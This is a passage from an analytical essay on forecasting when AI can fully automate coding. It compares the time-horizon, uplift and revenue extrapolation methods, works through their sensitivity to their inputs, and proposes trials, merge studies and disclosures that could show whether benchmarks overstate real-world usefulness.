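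Cotra gives a reason to doubt that any particular horizon is the right threshold. Like the commenter on Greenblatt's post, she points out that very long projects can usually be split into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign the pieces while others completed them, and they might keep making progress on a project of any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But if it worked fairly well, an Automated Coder could arrive at a horizon of a few weeks, and forecasters would learn little from longer horizons about what else AI could do.

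The horizon-based forecast moved again in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the model now used METR's revised task suite.

The August update then made coding uplift the preferred measure, added revenue as another, and kept time horizons as a third. It gives two main reasons for preferring uplift to time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how fast horizons will accelerate. The authors think both problems are smaller for uplift, but concede that horizons are easier to measure.

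Uplift measures how much AI helps with real work, so a forecaster who starts from it doesn't have to guess how much a benchmark score overstates usefulness.

### The uplift extrapolation

The simple version of the new method has three inputs: today's coding uplift u₀, the uplift U that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the time d in which uplift minus one doubles. The wait is

wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

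The formula subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. Suppose AI does a share p of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, u = 1 / (1 − p), and therefore

u − 1 = p / (1 − p)

The quantity u − 1 is the ratio of automated work to work that people still do. When u is 2x, the ratio is 1 and half the work is automated. When u is 20x, the ratio is 19 and 95% is automated. Assuming that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate is the same as assuming that the automated share follows a standard S-curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

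Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 20x in May 2028.

The AI Futures Project's full model, which includes AI's help with AI research and a doubling time that gets shorter, gives earlier dates. A reader of the project's update quoted the model's output for the uplift method with Kokotajlo's inputs as a median of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

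The result depends heavily on the first two inputs. The table gives the wait in months for a requirement of 20x.

| Coding uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 19 |

The requirement matters much less, as hoped. Using the full model's median of 32x instead of 20x adds three and a half months, and even 100x would add only a year. But much of the uncertainty has moved to the starting point. Starting from 1.04x instead of 4x adds 31 months at five months per doubling. By comparison, raising the required horizon from a month to 100 years adds about 41 months at four months per doubling. On these ranges, the new method is a modest improvement.

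### How good are the inputs?

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the estimate for newly recruited developers in METR's follow-up trial (2026), as roughly a lower bound. The 4x comes from the survey of Anthropic's staff. His 2x lies between them and also takes into account Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7x uplift for all labour in AI research.

Near 1x, the formula is very sensitive to the starting value. Starting at 1.02x instead of 1.04x adds a full doubling, although no existing trial is precise enough to distinguish the two. At 1x or below, the formula gives no date, because the gain over 1x is zero or negative and doubling it never produces a speedup. METR's interval for the newly recruited developers included such values. The method therefore can't start from a trial that finds no benefit, but an Automated Coder could still arrive.

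The doubling time relies even more on staff surveys. In seven months, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x, so uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually far ahead of the trend in Anthropic's capability index. Kokotajlo raises it to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt sense that uplift grows more slowly.

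This correction brings a benchmark back into the forecast, because it uses an index of test scores to determine how many months of normal progress the model represents. If usefulness grows more slowly than those scores, the corrected doubling time will still be too short.

Kokotajlo admits that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the bias has been increasing. That is right if, for example, they always report double the true gain, since a true rise from 0.125 to 1.5 is twelvefold, as is the reported rise from 0.25 to 3. It is not quite right if they overestimate their speed by a constant factor, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Dividing the reported speeds of 1.25x and 4x by 1.5 gives 0.83x and 2.7x. AI would then have slowed staff down at first, so the gain would have no doubling time. Dividing by 1.2 gives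 1.04x and 3.3x, so the gain would have doubled 5.8 times, which is faster growth than the staff reported.

If the bias increased, the true trend would be slower, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the first answer was accurate and the second was too high by a factor of 1.5. With the same correction for Mythos Preview, the doubling time would be about 4.6 months, close to Kokotajlo's five. If the second answer was twice the true value, the doubling time would be a little over six months.

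A bigger weakness is that the trend comes from two surveys that differ in other ways. The 1.25x is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x is a geometric mean for staff in a later poll. The authors would probably agree that this is poor data, since in December Kokotajlo called uplift a much better trend to extrapolate "if only we had the data". He also wished for a high-quality study every six months, but nobody has produced such a series.

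Kwa (2026) relies on the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic rather than on employees' self-reports. If each line is as good and as concise as before, several standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. That would support Kokotajlo's 2x figure, but it rests on a strong assumption about code quality. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

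Epoch AI (2026) used language models to estimate how long each contributor's daily work on the public code of OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. The share of days in one of the study's high-output groups rose from 7.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that uplift from AI was rising quickly at OpenAI too, but Epoch AI warns that the estimates are noisy and don't show that AI caused the rise.

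### Will uplift keep doubling?

Two surveys can't show whether a doubling time is constant. The forecasters expect it to shorten as an Automated Coder gets close, because AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. In their full model, the curve for the share of coding tasks automated would rise past 100% if it weren't capped there, so AI automates the last tasks sooner than it would on an ordinary S-curve.

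The reasons to expect slow progress on hard-to-check work also suggest that uplift will grow more slowly over time. AI will probably automate the easiest coding first, leaving tasks that need judgement or depend on poor feedback. If uplift minus one doubled every five months until uplift reached 5x, and every ten months after that, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become about 32. If AI never automated more than 90% of the work, uplift could never exceed 10x, and his forecast would fail even if he is right about today's trend.

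Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, raises a version of this problem. He thinks AI's unreliable judgement and its tendency not to do what people intend could become the bottleneck. These faults already reduce uplift, so the trend should partly reflect them. But if AI's judgement and its ability to do what people intend improve more slowly than its technical skill, and nothing can substitute for them, the trend will slow.

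Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, as a reason to expect an Automated Coder sooner. However, the tasks had verifiable answers, so the result doesn't show how good the model's judgement is when nobody can check it.

A reader objected that speeding up programmers is different from replacing them. If AI does 95% of the coding but can't do the remaining 5%, a company can work 20 times as fast with its engineers but can't finish anything without them. If it had to choose, it would keep the engineers and give up the AI tools. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers, shows how close it is to doing everything. This is reasonable if the remaining tasks are only somewhat harder than the ones AI already does. If a few of them are much harder, uplift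 could pass 20x or even 32x well before a company could do without engineers.

### Do three methods count as three pieces of evidence?

Uplift, revenue and time horizons give similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this agreement because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident. The authors as a group call it somewhat encouraging.

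The revenue method uses the finding that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. It assumes that growth will slow to five- to sevenfold a year, and it relies on a guess at how much revenue a company would have just after building an Automated Coder. At those rates, two people whose guesses differ tenfold would get dates 14 to 17 months apart. Readers also doubted that revenue tracks capability. A company can sell more of the same AI without bringing it closer to working alone, and competition can hold down revenue while the models improve.

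In the full model, the three methods differ mainly in how they set the capability level at which an Automated Coder arrives. All three model the growth of computing power and the effect of AI on research in the same way, so an error in either would shift all the dates together. The August update corrected one such error, which would have made the forecasts too early.

The same people also chose the inputs for all three. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 will tend to find a required horizon, uplift or revenue implausible if it implies 2040. The authors tried not to look at the results but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. The agreement therefore shows that each author's guesses are consistent with each other, which is weaker evidence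 than agreement between three independent measurements.

Kokotajlo adds a fourth method, based on the grading of *AI 2027*. The scenario reaches full automation of coding 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.3 years and happen in mid-2027, and at 60% it would happen in early 2028. He moved his forecast a month earlier because of this method. But the grades depend on time horizons, revenue and uplift, so it partly counts the same evidence again.

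A test of agreement would be more convincing if people who disagree about timelines set the inputs separately. Even the people who wrote the update adjust its results differently. Kokotajlo mostly accepts them. Lifland moves his dates later because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of training data could slow progress. Halstead thinks the model's results are too certain, and lowers its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

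All of these forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or AI companies slow it down, a late Automated Coder won't count against the forecasts, and anyone grading them will first have to estimate how much of the delay was deliberate.

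## What evidence would settle the size of the gap?

Some measurements could indicate which of the two camps is right before an Automated Coder arrives, because the camps expect different results from them. Waiting to see when one arrives would also settle the question, but too late for anyone who needs a forecast now.

If the gap is small or closing, then within months of a jump in benchmark scores, maintainers should merge a larger share of AI patches, trials should find more uplift, and agents should complete more real tasks without help. If there is a large gap in trend, all of these will still improve, but they will fall further behind the scores with each generation of models. One way to tell is to measure the delay between when models can do four-hour benchmark tasks and when they can do four-hour jobs from real work, then repeat this for eight and sixteen hours. A short delay each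 time would mean a small gap, a long but steady delay would mean a large gap in level, and a growing delay would mean a gap in trend.

Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing about automation from METR's benchmark. If he is right, then of two models released at about the same time, the one with the longer time horizon should be no more useful on average. The models have to be of similar age because newer ones are better at nearly everything. METR's (2026) study of merge decisions contains one suitable pair, GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were released less than three months apart. GPT-5, the newer model, had a slightly longer horizon than Opus 4 when measured by the tests, but one only half as long when measured by the maintainers' decisions. One pair is too few to settle the question, but a few dozen would be a fair test.

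### Results that fit both views

Another saturated benchmark wouldn't settle the argument. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham and Adamczewski drew different lessons from Winograd schemas, an old test of whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Burnham recalled that a high score was once on a list of signs that AGI had arrived, and models have since more or less saturated the test. He thinks this was a real sign that computers could handle language, and that this ability alone would have been very valuable. Adamczewski thinks AI would have had little impact if it had stopped improving there.

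A low score on a hard new benchmark wouldn't settle the size of the gap either. Forecasters who think the gap is small will expect the score to rise within a year, and those who think it is large will see the score as proof that earlier tests left something out. Rising AI use is also consistent with both views. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, but this doesn't show how much more research got done.

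Faster growth in time horizons is also ambiguous while the measurements are so imprecise. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. A gap in trend is the difference between two growth rates, so measuring it well requires knowing how fast benchmark performance is growing.

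### Asking the same maintainers again

Researchers could repeat METR's study with newer models and the same maintainers to see whether merge rates rise as fast as test scores. In the first study, merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points.

A repeat should have 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For that, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 to get there 80% of the time). If the true difference is 9.6 points a year, then

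required standard error = 9.6 / 2.8 ≈ 3.4

required increase in data = (5.5 / 3.4)² ≈ 2.6

The second line assumes that errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. On that assumption, a repeat would need about 770 AI patches, compared with the 296 that METR's maintainers reviewed. The original study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

More patches from the same five models might not be enough, though. METR calculated the standard error as if those five were the only models of interest, which leaves out quirks of individual models, such as GPT-5's poor code quality. If such quirks typically put a model's gap five points above or below the trend, they alone would give a trend fitted to these five release dates a standard error of about five points a year, however many patches the maintainers read. With ten models spread evenly over three years, that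 standard error would be less than two points a year. The number of models and the time they span therefore probably limit the precision of the trend more than the number of patches does.

The main cost is the maintainers' time, since they work by the hour. Seeing the same issue repeatedly doesn't seem to affect their decisions. METR found that the chance of a merge changed by only 1.6 points per round of reviews, with a standard error of 3.7. Changes in standards over the years could cause a more serious bias. METR warns that maintainers may judge code differently once AI writes and reviews more of it, and a looser standard would make the models appear to have improved. Including some of the 2024 patches in every round would help detect such a change.

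A repeat would also need harder issues than those in SWE-bench Verified. Once models score near a benchmark's ceiling, merge rates will catch up with test scores even if real progress is slow. The share of test-passing patches that maintainers merge is the best measure to track, because the gap in percentage points can widen even when that share stays constant. METR also suggests measuring how long AI and people each take to finish a patch, including reviews and revisions, instead of judging a single attempt.

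### Tasks from work logs

Merge decisions cover only one part of one occupation. To cover a whole job, researchers could draw tasks at random from everything a company's staff did in one year, keep them private and try every new model on them. Random sampling would stop designers from favouring work that is easy to specify and check. Reusing the same tasks would show how performance changes over time as well as how high it is. OpenAI's success rates can't reliably show that change while its researchers keep changing what they delegate.

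The sample has to be drawn from all the tasks people do, not just those in records of AI use. METR (2026), analyzing its staff's coding transcripts, notes that people mostly use AI for tasks they expect it to do well, so a high success rate on those tasks is weak evidence of how well it would do the ones they kept for themselves. The year the sample comes from matters too, because recent logs include tasks that people took on only because AI had made them easy.

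Collecting this evidence would be expensive. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that paying experts $75 an hour to do GDPval's 1,320 tasks, which take only seven hours on average, would cost about $700,000, excluding the cost of designing and reviewing the tasks. Work that is hard to check also needs human graders each time a new model is tested.

The main bias arises because log entries leave out some of what the employee knew about the client or the code. If researchers write this down for the model, they do part of the job themselves, but without it the model may fail at tasks where any newcomer would also have failed.

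Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for AI companies to optimize for them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the results. Burnham suggested keeping two very different private tests, one of dull temporary office work and one of video games, to see whether models improve on both at once. He admitted that a company might happen to have bought training tasks that resemble one of them.

Epoch AI has some evidence that skills carry over to unfamiliar work. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI hasn't named, and they do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. But a computer can check a MirrorCode program, and Epoch AI leaves open how far the gains extend to work that is harder to verify. If they extend fully to that work, the main argument for a gap in trend fails.

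### One person's three tasks

Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried a much quicker version in February 2026. He picked three tasks he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it, and wrote down when he expected AI to succeed. He counted a task as a success if he would use the result himself.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
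|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with made-up footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

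Ho finds writing an article easier than building the interface, but he expects AI to manage the article about a year later, partly because AI companies have trouble measuring good writing. If AI manages the article first, that would count against the argument that AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check.

His third task illustrates how agents' abilities can lag far behind benchmark results yet improve at a similar rate. He cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline time horizons but grow about as fast. He therefore gives agents that could barely copy and paste an even chance of doing the whole task within two and a half years.

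An advantage of Ho's test is that models had probably not seen the interface's code in training, because Epoch AI had shared it with only a handful of people. But three tasks are too few to test his probabilities. If they are right and the tasks are independent, there is a 77% chance that AI will do none of the tasks by the end of 2026, so three failures would not be surprising. Results from a few hundred people would be far more informative, and Ho urges economists, lawyers and mathematicians to try the same thing.

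Ho is also the only judge, he knows which work is the AI's, and his standards may have changed by 2028. He put in only as much effort as he would on an ordinary working day, so someone more skilled with agents might get a better result from the same model. Even success on all three tasks wouldn't mean AI could do his job, because he would shift to the work it still did badly.

### Can a better trial replace METR's?

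Neither Ho's test nor a sample from work logs measures uplift. METR designed its second trial to measure it, but developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR has since proposed several alternatives.

| Design | What it identifies | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial | Speedup over no AI on people's own tasks | High pay | A few days may not represent normal work |
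| Fixed task | Speedup on one task that everyone does | Moderate | The task may suit AI unusually well |
| Randomising by developer | Effect on all of a person's work | Many more participants | Keen AI users refuse to join |
| Observational data | How use and output change across many people | Low | People choose when to use AI |
| Questionnaires | How much people think AI helps | Very low | People misjudge their own productivity |

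METR hopes that a shorter trial, possibly with higher pay, would persuade more people to work without AI. This may not work for long, because developers give up more by working without AI as the tools improve.

Giving every participant a fixed task and some AI avoids the problem, as in METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Researchers could repeat this with each new model and multiply the speedups, much as statisticians link yearly price changes into a long series. Each round would need new participants, since people who had already solved the task would be faster with any model. To look for a gap in trend, researchers could use two tasks, one that a program can score and one that only experts can judge. If newer models repeatedly brought a much smaller speedup on the expert-judged task, that would be strong evidence of such a gap.

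In a trial that randomises by developer, each person uses AI for every task or for none. METR expects this to reduce selection bias among tasks but worsen it among people. It could also capture gains that a trial of single tasks misses. In METR's transcript analysis, the person with the largest time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Comparing everything developers finish in a month would include the benefit of running agents in parallel.

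The transcript analysis also shows the limits of observational data. METR had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x per person, and METR treats them as a loose upper limit on uplift. In eight pull requests from one person, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that person would never have done without AI. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates for OpenAI's Codex.

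A constant bias wouldn't affect the trend much, but this one probably grows. As agents become cheaper and better, people will take on more optional work, so estimated savings could rise quickly even if the value of the work didn't.

Researchers can ask people about value directly. The median respondent to METR's (2026) survey reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value. This fits the idea that AI leads people to do extra work of little importance. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

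METR wants to survey the same people again, which would cancel out any bias that stays constant. It also suggests attaching real consequences to one of the questions. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, and people might answer that question more carefully if METR could take the tools away.

### What AI companies could publish

AI companies already have records that no outside study could match, and they could publish more of them at little cost. OpenAI estimates that the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents complete without help rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. It also reports success rates by kind of work, and argues that AI companies should be required to publish such indicators.

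Figures like these would be more informative about the gap if companies also reported how many minutes people spend correcting agents. If the gap is closing, the minutes spent on each kind of task should fall as benchmark scores rise. The main bias is that staff choose what to delegate and companies choose what to publish. A company could reduce the bias from its staff's choices by giving each kind of task the same weight every month, whatever they delegated.

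Outside inspectors can help with the second problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated speedup varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

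If METR's attribution is right, AI is very useful for at least one kind of real work, making better models. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the index it used to measure improvement covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real gains. Someone who thinks the gap is large could therefore accept the whole finding and still argue that AI mainly helps Anthropic produce higher test scores.

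Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. An inspection would be more convincing if the company agreed beforehand to let METR publish specific numbers, whatever they turned out to be.

### Forecasts made before the results

Registering forecasts or bets in advance takes almost no effort and stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result, though it doesn't measure the gap itself. Marcus, in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, called the participants' forecasts one of the most interesting parts of METR's first trial. Both the developers and the outside experts had expected AI to save time. Without those forecasts, it would have been easy to claim that everyone knew AI was no help on large, mature projects.

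The estimated speedup at Anthropic, by contrast, was higher than people had expected. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. But METR's range starts at 1.3x, the top of Greenblatt's, so his error may have been smaller than the central estimate of 2x suggests.

The main bias comes from forecasters choosing questions with clear answers, which are usually about benchmark scores. A good bet on the size of the gap needs a real-world measure for which the two camps predict different numbers.

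Some forecasts of uplift come close to this. Respondents to METR's survey estimated their gain in value at 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x a year later. Kokotajlo's inputs imply that coding uplift at the leading AI company will be about 3.6x by March 2027. Both forecasts could be right, because they concern different people and different kinds of uplift. METR would like staff at AI companies to be asked the same questions, which would remove the difference in people, but the answers would still be self-reports.

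To avoid relying on self-reports, the two sides could bet on whether the maintainers in METR's study will merge a larger share of the test-passing patches from the best model of mid-2027 than they did from Sonnet 4.5. Some of the old patches could be mixed in to check that the maintainers' standards haven't changed.
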